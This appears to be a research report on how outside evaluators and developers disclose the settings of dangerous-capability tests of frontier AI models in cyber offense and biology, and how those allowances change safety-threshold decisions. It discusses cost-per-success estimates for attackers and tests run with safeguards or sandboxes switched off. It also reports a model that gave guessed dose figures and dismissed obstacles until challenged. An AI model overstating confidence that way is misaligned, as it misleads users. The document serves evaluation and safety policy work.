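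## What do outside evaluators disclose, and what do reporting standards ask for?

Outside evaluators sometimes disclose the settings that developers leave out. One of the clearest examples is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American institutes published a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026.

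They tested the model on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the range once. Since the successful attempt reached step 32, the other nine must have stopped at about step 15 on average:

(10 × 17 − 32) / 9 = 15.3

Reporting the number of attempts also lets readers judge how uncertain the result is. Kimi K3 finished this range in 1 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 44.5% (95% confidence interval). It might be about as reliable as GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, or far less reliable.

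UK AISI and CAISI also say that the model began with access to the network, that nobody was defending the network, and that its designers had built in a route to the goal. They don't describe the scaffold or tools, or say whether wall-clock time was limited.

### Do the settings match AISI's own?

AISI uses the same main settings when it tests models on this range alone. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, each model also had 100 million tokens per run and usually ten runs. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as step 11 in both reports, which is some evidence that the undisclosed settings were similar too.

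The match is weaker for older models. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, it used Claude Opus 4.5 as a comparison, which had only five runs at 100 million tokens. By July, Opus 4.5's average came from ten runs, apparently because AISI had added more. AISI had never run GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7 beyond 10 million tokens.

AISI discloses further details in the July comparison that could affect a score. It ran the open-weight models on servers operated by companies other than their developers. It didn't tailor its setup to these models, and thinks it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly as a result. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the narrow cyber tasks, AISI retried them, so a few tasks may have had more than the standard five attempts.

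AISI had capped those narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens, and it tested whether the cap affected its conclusion. With 50 million tokens and 96 tasks instead of 70, each open model still matched the same closed models. Reporting this test is more useful than reporting the cap alone, because it shows that the estimated gap between open and closed models on these tasks doesn't depend on the cap.

The Kimi K3 report is much less complete on ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI don't give the number of attempts, the token or turn limit, or the rule for combining attempts. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it didn't reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so its entire score came from intermediate steps.

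The zero is stronger evidence of low capability if the model had more attempts at each flaw. With one attempt per flaw, a model with a 7% chance of reaching code execution each time would still score zero 5% of the time. With five attempts per flaw, a model would need a chance as low as 1.5% per attempt to score zero that often. The report's phrase "0/41 samples" suggests one attempt per flaw, but it could also describe pooled results.

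The table uses the same labels as the table of developers' system cards. The last two rows come from developers' cards, which include SecureBio's and METR's findings.

| Test | Attempts | Tokens or turns | Time | Information supplied | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | Stated: 10 | Stated: 100 million tokens | Absent | Stated: access to the network | Absent |
| Kimi K3 on ExploitBench | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: a known flaw | Absent |
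| Open-weight models on narrow cyber tasks | Stated: 5 | Stated: 2.5 million tokens | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated: an objective, but no flaw or route | Partly: no public internet |
| GPT-6 Astra on protein design | Absent | Absent | Partly: a limit of unstated length | Absent | Absent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 on three AI research tasks | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

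The government institutes disclose the most about attempts and tokens, but they leave out time and tools. The three private evaluators disclose almost nothing in these columns. All three tested models before release, on terms they had to agree on with the developer, whereas Kimi K3 was already public.

### Irregular's results in two versions

OpenAI's system card and Irregular's website both describe Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra. In CyScenarioBench, one of the three sets of tests, a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. Both accounts report that Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, but neither gives the number of attempts.

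If every scenario had the same number of attempts, there must have been at least seven per scenario, because no smaller number can produce an average that rounds to 59%. (With five each, 29 successes out of 50 would be 58%, and 30 would be 60%.) The number of attempts also affects how much we can conclude from the scenario that Astra never solved. With seven attempts, Astra could have a 35% chance of success on each and still fail all of them 5% of the time. With thirty attempts, the chance of success that would give the same 5% risk is under 10%.

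Each version also contains information that the other lacks:

| Detail | Developer's card | Evaluator's page |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet | Stated: none | Absent |
| Browser's content sandbox | Absent | Stated: switched off |
| FrontierCyber results by difficulty | Hardest category only | All four categories |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the short "Atomic" tasks | Absent | Stated |
| Cost per success compared with Sol | About one-third | Lower, with no figure |
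| Attempts, tokens, turns, time limit, scaffold | Absent | Absent |

The most serious omission from the card is that Irregular, by its own account, switched off the browser's sandbox for its tests. The sandbox normally confines web content, and Irregular explains that a complete attack would also have to escape it. OpenAI lists previously unknown browser flaws among Astra's successes in these tests. It does say that no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target, but it doesn't mention in the card that this browser was one of the weakened ones.

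The missing breakdown matters less, but it shows that Astra improved most on the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easiest. On FrontierCyber, Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, which suggests that the predictions are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

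Of the two, the card gives more detail about internet access. This matters particularly for Irregular because a setup error left the connection open in some of its earlier tests.

OpenAI's figure for cost per success also depends on settings that neither version gives. Irregular's measure divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts at $5 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce four, and ten at $40 produce five, the cost per success is $50, $25 and $80. AISI and Irregular's joint study found this pattern, in which cost per success falls and then rises as the budget for each attempt grows. Too small a budget wastes money on attempts that end just short of success, and too large a budget wastes it on attempts that have already gone wrong. Astra's cost might therefore be more or less than a third of Sol's under a different cap. OpenAI notes that the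 comparison assumes the same price per token for both models, so it effectively compares how many tokens they used.

### Sol's changing scores

Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, gives two settings that are missing from both versions of the Astra results. The company says it tested Sol without the cyber safeguards in the released product and took the FrontierCyber rates from whichever scaffold performed best. Choosing the scaffold after seeing the results is a sensible way to look for a model's maximum ability, but the resulting rates partly reflect luck.

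Sol's scores also changed between the two reports:

| Test | Sol in its own report | Sol in the Astra report |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 34 of 226 (15.0%) |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 28% | 27% |
| Atomic: network attacks | 98% | 94% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% |
| Atomic: evasion | 56% | 51% |

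The CyScenarioBench figures make sense if Irregular dropped one scenario that Sol had solved in roughly a third to a half of its attempts. The FrontierCyber figures are harder to explain. If Irregular only added challenges, Sol must have solved 15 of the 29 new ones, although it had solved fewer than one in ten of the old ones. Either the new challenges were much easier for Sol, or Irregular changed something else, such as the scaffold or the number of attempts.

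The Atomic results are also odd because Astra solved only 20 of the 22 tasks, while Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 at least once in the earlier report. Astra averaged 100% in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must have been in evasion, where its average was about the same as Sol's. Astra may have had fewer attempts, but Irregular doesn't say whether it did.

None of this undermines the later report's comparison of Astra and Sol, since Irregular says it used the same snapshot of FrontierCyber for both. In that report, Sol's success rate was 15.0% and Astra's was 38.1%. A reader who took Sol's score from the earlier report instead would start from 9.6% and overstate the increase.

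### SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores

OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's biology tests does give one important detail about scoring. SecureBio leaves out the questions that a model refuses and reports the share of the rest that it gets right:

correct answers / (all questions − refusals)

If refused questions are excluded, a model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20 scores 62.5% instead of 50%. With this correction, Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. OpenAI doesn't give the number of refusals, so the uncorrected score is unknown. A similar correction on one of OpenAI's own biology tests raised Astra's score from 48.4% to 63.5%.

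The corrected score is a better estimate of what the model knows only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. The refused questions may be the most hazardous and the hardest. SecureBio could have checked this by giving the same test to the version of Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, but these scores come from the ordinary pre-release version.

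The number of attempts is also missing, as are the time and compute limits that earlier models failed to meet on the protein design task.

### Ten business days with Mythos 5.1

An evaluator's access to a model is also an allowance. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR had access to it for ten business days, through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. METR tested its AI research ability with three tasks: doing open-ended research and writing a report, finding a faster way to train a small language model, and judging conceptual arguments.

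METR relied mainly on other evidence. According to METR's statement in the system card, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also used a source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers therefore can't judge part of the evidence for that limit, which is what they most need from an outside evaluator.

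The statement describes the test results only in words. Mythos 5.1 did much better than two other Claude models at speeding up training, but fell short of experts on the other two tests. METR thinks the model is probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. METR may well be right, but ten business days is little time to set up even one such project, run it several times and judge the results.

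Running attempts in parallel helps only if the developer allows enough of them at once. Ten consecutive attempts as long as GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, for example, would take almost 18 days. A short period of access also leaves less time to notice a fault in the test, fix it and start again. (AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.)

Evaluators may face limits on the type of access they get as well as on how long it lasts. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot AI hosted it. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is therefore based on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for the other models use several kinds of task. They disclose this difference and give the Kimi K3 estimate a wider margin of error.

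Developers may also control what an evaluator publishes. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. By contrast, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers public models, comes with the raw data and analysis code, so others can check the work. But METR tests public models later and skips some because its capacity is limited, so outsiders get this better evidence only after the developer has decided to release the model.

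### What STREAM and AISI ask evaluators to report

The most detailed reporting standard for these tests is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. A report can meet each criterion at a minimum level or earn full credit. These are the requirements that bear on allowances:

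| Setting | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | The number of runs |
| Tokens and time | Nothing | The maximum allowed |
| Prompts | A brief description | How evaluators designed them, with examples if possible |
| Answer format | Multiple choice, short answer or another type | Any change from the test designer's method, with a reason |
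| Tools and scaffold | What the model had, in outline | A detailed description |
| Safeguards | Which were active | How hard evaluators tried to get around them |
| Other conditions | Results with different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there were none | Summary figures, or a reason for not testing |

A developer could meet the minimum level without revealing how many times it ran a test or how many tokens the model had, even though both can change the score as much as the tools do. AISI and Irregular ask for much of this missing information. They want evaluators to publish token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or tight limits. Their list leaves out attempts, hints and tools, but the two lists together cover nearly every allowance.

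Judged by the minimum for tools and scaffolds, the Kimi K3 report would fail, despite being one of the best on budgets. (STREAM doesn't officially cover cyber tests, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be easy to extend.)

STREAM also includes a model answer for reporting results under different conditions, using an invented AI model:

| Scaffold | Limit | Attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
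| Standard | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 | 47.3% |
| Improved | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 | 52.6% |
| Improved | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% |

The second row isolates the effect of the scaffold, which adds 5.3 points. The third row changes both the limit and the scoring rule, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the other 11.1 points. A fourth row, with the extended limit and the mean of five, would have separated the two effects. The example still gives more information than most real reports do.

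McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving an independent body, such as an AI security institute, the details that might help an attacker, and publishing a statement from that body. This would let a developer keep a hazardous prompt private while someone else confirms that the test was thorough. It would work less well for evaluators who already depend on the developer for access.

STREAM covers only reporting, so a test with a perfect score could still be a poor one. A developer could earn full credit for stating that it gave a model far too few tokens, though readers would at least be able to see the problem.

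### How well have developers complied?

In July 2025, just before STREAM appeared, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared what seven developers said about repeated attempts and tools in their safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported pass@k scores on capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic also reported pass@5 on a virology test, and OpenAI often reported pass@1 on tests of AI self-improvement and a consensus of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither repeated attempts nor tools, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no tests at all.

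*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then applied STREAM to three reports from the spring of 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met each of eight and partly met each of another eight. No report met any of the other seven, which included the criterion on prompts, tools, scaffolds and limits.

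Reporting on individual tests was less complete than that total suggests. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Each company also included details that another left out. For the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

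OpenAI's use of that test shows why such details matter. On the version OpenAI used, in which the model picks a single correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, hiding o3's improvement. OpenAI named the format it used but could hardly have flagged the difference, because SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation.

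These results aren't a fair measure of whether companies follow STREAM, because all three reports came out before it did. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they applied, and they chose companies that already disclosed more than most. For the scoring, two people assessed most tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

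The September 2026 cards only partly support that impression. Anthropic gave every setting for its viral capsid test, which none of the 2025 reports did for any test, but Anthropic and OpenAI both left out the number of attempts on ExploitGym.

### Which requirements are binding?

STREAM, AISI's recommendations and the guidance on automated benchmark evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, are all voluntary. The NIST guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results.

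The European Union's AI Act goes further and legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to document their adversarial testing. The act doesn't specify a number of attempts or tokens. The safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice adds some detail, including that developers should work as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they are complying with the act.

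That request is stricter than a reporting rule in one respect, because a developer can't satisfy it just by disclosing a budget that is too small. But the full report under the code goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, so a developer could meet all its obligations without telling outside readers the number of attempts.

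## When do these settings change a safety decision?

A pass is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model passes a test without cheating, it can do the task under those conditions, and anyone who can recreate them can get it to do the same. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the hints, time, attempts and tools the evaluator allowed. It rules out the capability for a particular attacker only if the evaluator allowed at least as much help, time and tool access as that attacker would have, and ran enough attempts that they were unlikely to miss an occasional success.

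Developers sometimes have to act before they have proof either way. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Before finishing its tests, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical level and had delayed parts of its development and release.

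Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a developer can justify lighter safeguards only if the model fails dangerous-capability tests convincingly. AISI calls the argument from such failures an "inability" argument and published a template for it in 2024. A failure under a tight token cap adds little to this argument, because an attacker could raise the cap.

### Four verdicts on one task

AISI gives an illustration in which a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, and warns that this rise could push a model over a capability threshold. Suppose that both rates apply to a single task, that attempts are independent, and that a developer must strengthen its safeguards if the model has at least a 50% chance of solving the task. Ten attempts raise the chances to 40% and 97% by the pass@k formula, so the model reaches the threshold only when it has both ten attempts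 and 50 million tokens for each.

| Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Most tokens used | Chance of at least one success | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 2 million | 5% | No |
| 2 million | 10 | 20 million | 40% | No |
| 50 million | 1 | 50 million | 30% | No |
| 50 million | 10 | 500 million | 97% | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. Raising only the budget or only the number of attempts leaves its score below the threshold, but raising both puts it far above. An evaluator who tested each change separately would have missed this.

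An attacker could also cross the line with far fewer than 500 million tokens. Twenty-five attempts of 2 million tokens each use the same total as one attempt of 50 million, but they give a 72% chance of success instead of 30%. Fourteen of these attempts are enough to pass 50%.

The developer sees only the results of its own runs, not these probabilities. With a true success rate of 5%, there is a 60% chance that all ten attempts fail, so this model will most likely score zero at 2 million tokens.

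The assumption of a single task also matters. If a model averages 5% because it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, extra attempts add nothing. A developer therefore needs results for each task before applying a rule like this one.

### A score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80

Real results can fall very close to a threshold. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 on its long-form virology tasks notable. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other.

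Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts the 0.81 is based on, and a margin of 0.01 over 0.80 is hard to establish. If scores on individual attempts had a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of ten attempts would have a standard error of 0.016, larger than the margin. It would take about 100 attempts to put 0.81 two standard errors above 0.80. A somewhat lower token cap could also have lowered the score to 0.79.

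Yet a score of 0.79 would probably not have changed the safety decision. The task relates to Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, which covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. Anthropic had already treated less capable models as having reached CB-1, and it applies the matching safeguards to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also judges several tests together. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, above the mark of 0.221. On DNA screening, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen, and even the lower level of concern requires all ten. Moderate changes in the allowances would probably not reverse either result.

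The upper threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and a narrow margin there could matter more. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it, but chose to apply the same expanded restrictions on dual-use biology as for Mythos 5. If a developer adds safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, the exact test result matters less.

### Raising the budget until it stops helping

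One way to set the budget is to raise it until the success curve flattens. The score then depends on the model and its scaffold instead of an arbitrary cap, and evaluators don't have to guess who the attacker is. This is affordable for many tasks. AISI's attempts with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of its 96 narrow cyber tasks would cost about $4,800.

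But the curve may not flatten within any budget available to the evaluator. In the example, the success rate has risen sixfold by 50 million tokens and may still be rising, so the evaluator can't yet reach a conclusion with this method.

The point at which using more tokens stops raising scores also changes as new models are released. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared scores with the number of tokens used on general benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Returns diminished for models from every half-year examined, but newer models' scores generally peaked at a higher number of tokens. An evaluator who found a plateau last year would therefore have to look for it again with this year's models.

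### The lowest cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for reporting cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) alongside success rates, because it reflects what an attacker should expect to pay.

Irregular gives two examples from its own challenges, both with a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost per success |
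|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Success rates this low look reassuring, but many criminals could afford these sums. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved.

The dollar figures are less precise than they look. One success in 24 attempts would give a success rate of about 4.16%. If that was Irregular's sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the true cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. Even if $965 is exactly right, it is an average, so an attacker who spent that much, enough for 24 attempts, would have a 36% chance of failing every time.

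AISI suggests using the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. The second challenge shows why that budget may be small. Irregular let attempts run for up to 1,000 turns, and failures cost about $42 each on average, far more than successes. If every success cost less than $10, stopping all attempts at $10 would cut the cost per success from $965 to about $240.

The same calculation works for the four-case example. Suppose an attempt with a cap of 50 million tokens costs $10, AISI's average, and one with a cap of 2 million costs a twenty-fifth as much, or 40 cents. Each success then costs $33 on average at the larger cap and $8 at the smaller one. With $20, an attacker could make two attempts at the larger cap and have a 51% chance of at least one success, or make 50 at the smaller cap and have a 92% chance, even though each of those attempts is less likely to succeed.

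An evaluator can use this method to spend money efficiently, but not to decide how much to spend in total. The evaluator also has to apply it to each task separately. If an evaluator limited every task in a suite to 2 million tokens because that was cheapest on average, it would record failures on every task that needs more, including the 8% that AISI's models solved only after 10 million.

### What a named attacker could afford

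Of these methods, basing the settings on a particular attacker's means fits a safety decision best, because capability thresholds usually describe an attacker already. CB-1 concerns individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science degrees, while CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team. That team could pay for more attempts and better tools, so an evaluator should allow both when testing for CB-2.

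For cyberattacks by criminals with limited resources, Irregular considers operations costing $100 or even $1,000 to be within reach. AISI's prices for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range turn $1,000 into very different numbers of attempts:

| Model | Cost per run | Full runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 |

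Extra attempts may not help much if the model is weak. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, and hundreds of retries might all stop at the same step. DeepSeek does save money on easier work. Across the narrow tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

To rule out success, the evaluator has to make more attempts than the attacker could. Suppose n attempts all fail. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one for which

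(1 − p)^n = 0.05

An attacker who can afford m attempts then has at most this chance of success:

1 − 0.05^(m/n)

If m and n are equal, the limit is 95%. In other words, ten failures alone don't exclude a model that would very probably succeed at least once in another ten attempts. To bring the limit below 50%, the evaluator needs about 4.3 times as many attempts as the attacker. For the attacker with $1,000 and Opus, that means 48 failed runs, at a cost of about $4,100. (Partial progress can justify fewer. A model that never gets past the first few steps is much less likely to be one lucky run from success.)

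Pricing errors can also reverse a verdict. In April 2026 the writer Drew Breunig estimated that each Claude Mythos Preview attempt at The Last Ones cost $12,500. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this estimate priced every token as output, although input tokens cost a fifth as much. He scales up AISI's $85 figure for Opus by Mythos Preview's higher list price and gets a few hundred dollars per attempt. Since the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the cost per success falls from about $42,000 to roughly $1,400. A small criminal group could not come close to affording $42,000, but $1,400 is close to Irregular's $1,000.

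Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of general benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year, though his estimates vary widely with the method. If hacking followed the same trend, an attack that costs $10,000 now would cost about $140 in a year. A developer that rules out an attacker because the attack would cost too much should therefore set a date for repeating the test. Irregular recommends allowing a margin for attackers who use better software than the evaluator's, and suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs.

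### Parity with human experts

A developer can also give a model roughly the same resources a human expert would get. This makes most sense when the threshold is about replacing experts, as CB-2 is. Anthropic's RNA design test compares the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The result is easy to explain, and the human scores provide a standard that the developer didn't invent.

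However, a model and an expert given equal time can cost very different amounts. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task for $1.73, according to AISI figures that Crosley quotes, while an expert took about 12 hours. At $100 an hour, the expert's work would cost about $1,200, enough for nearly 700 attempts by the model. Allowing one attempt each is a reasonable way to compare their skill, but an attacker choosing between hiring the expert and running the model would compare what the same money buys.

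### Do generous allowances overstate the risk?

A sceptic can object that few attackers work under such favourable conditions. Real attackers face defenders, suffer consequences when they fail, and can't always tell whether they have succeeded.

The objection about defenders can change a verdict. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

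p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 30% and d at 50%, this comes to 46%, down from 97% for the best case in the earlier table. That is below the 50% line, so the developer would no longer have to act.

AISI's results don't establish how large d is. Zero Energy had no defenders, although Help Net Security reports that its machines had automated protection. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said they don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

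Success is particularly hard to recognise in biology. When experts tested Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors. A person with only basic training may therefore be unable to pick the best of ten plans, in which case a best-of-ten score would overstate the help they get.

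These are good reasons to discount a score, but not to test with tight limits. A token cap is a poor way to account for defenders because it restricts work they couldn't detect as much as work they could. An attacker who develops an exploit on a private copy of a program can use 50 million tokens without alerting anyone. It is better to measure what the model can do with generous allowances, then subtract for defenders in a separate, stated step. Readers who disagree with the value of d can then substitute their own without repeating the test.

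Cost per success already includes the cost of failed attempts, so failures need no separate discount. Detection also matters less to attackers who don't care which victim they reach. If an attacker has a 46% chance against each of two similar networks and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is 71%.

Some real defences are also weaker than the sceptic assumes. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. In July, AISI's engineers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of their own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. Crosley reports that a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one identified some. This was a single exercise, but it suggests that d varies greatly between networks. A developer deciding on a release has to consider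 the poorly defended ones too.

Overstating the risk also causes problems. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the model's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending networks. A developer who assumed the worst about every allowance would cause these problems even where the danger was remote. This is another reason to name the attacker, since an evaluator who allows "as much as possible" has no reason to stop at any particular budget.

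### When the developer sets the limits

Anthropic ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, though outside testers also contributed to its decisions. A developer that tests its own model chooses the hints, time, attempts and tools allowed, sets the threshold score, and decides how to respond to the result. It also bears the cost of delay and stronger safeguards, so it has a reason to prefer limits that keep the score low.

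A company also has reasons to prefer high scores. OpenAI advertised Astra's perfect ExploitBench result on its launch page, presumably because many customers want a model that is good at security work. Both companies have also made cautious decisions to their own disadvantage, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra. Nothing here suggests that either company chose low limits to avoid a threshold.

The policies nevertheless leave developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI's definition of the Critical level, for example, doesn't give a success rate or a cost. One of the two ways to meet it is to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A developer could read that wording as requiring one success in a hundred attempts, or success in most of them.

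OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for its biology tests, partly by surveying outside experts. It consulted 14 for the test on how a virus evolves alongside a plasmid. Surveying experts limits the company's freedom to choose a convenient threshold, but an expert who names a worrying score has to assume what data, tools and time were available to reach it. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer fixes those conditions along with it.

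A developer could further limit its own discretion by publishing the allowances and the mark before it tests the model. It could also commit to making more attempts, or asking an outside evaluator to repeat the test, whenever a score lands close to the mark. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that helps with the extra attempts by continuing a test where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise or stable. The commitment has to cover scores on both sides of the mark, because if a developer repeated only the tests its model had narrowly passed and used the new results, luck alone would turn some passes into failures.

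### When more allowance changes nothing

On some tests the settings stop mattering because the model succeeds with very little. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. More effort could not have raised the score, so a decision based on it would have been the same at any of the settings tested. (The score pools five attempts per flaw, so Astra's success rate on a single attempt could still vary with effort.)

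This holds only for the test, not the model in general. OpenAI reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer version of ExploitBench, which has 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Allowances still matter in this range, since Sol scored lower under the turn limit.

OpenAI reported before the launch that, in the newer test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws while working on the ones it had been given, and used them in its attacks. This was the test's most relevant result for the Critical threshold, more so than the 39.0%. A lower turn limit might have kept OpenAI from seeing it, but once OpenAI had, a lower score under tighter limits could not count as evidence that Astra was unable to find and use unknown flaws.
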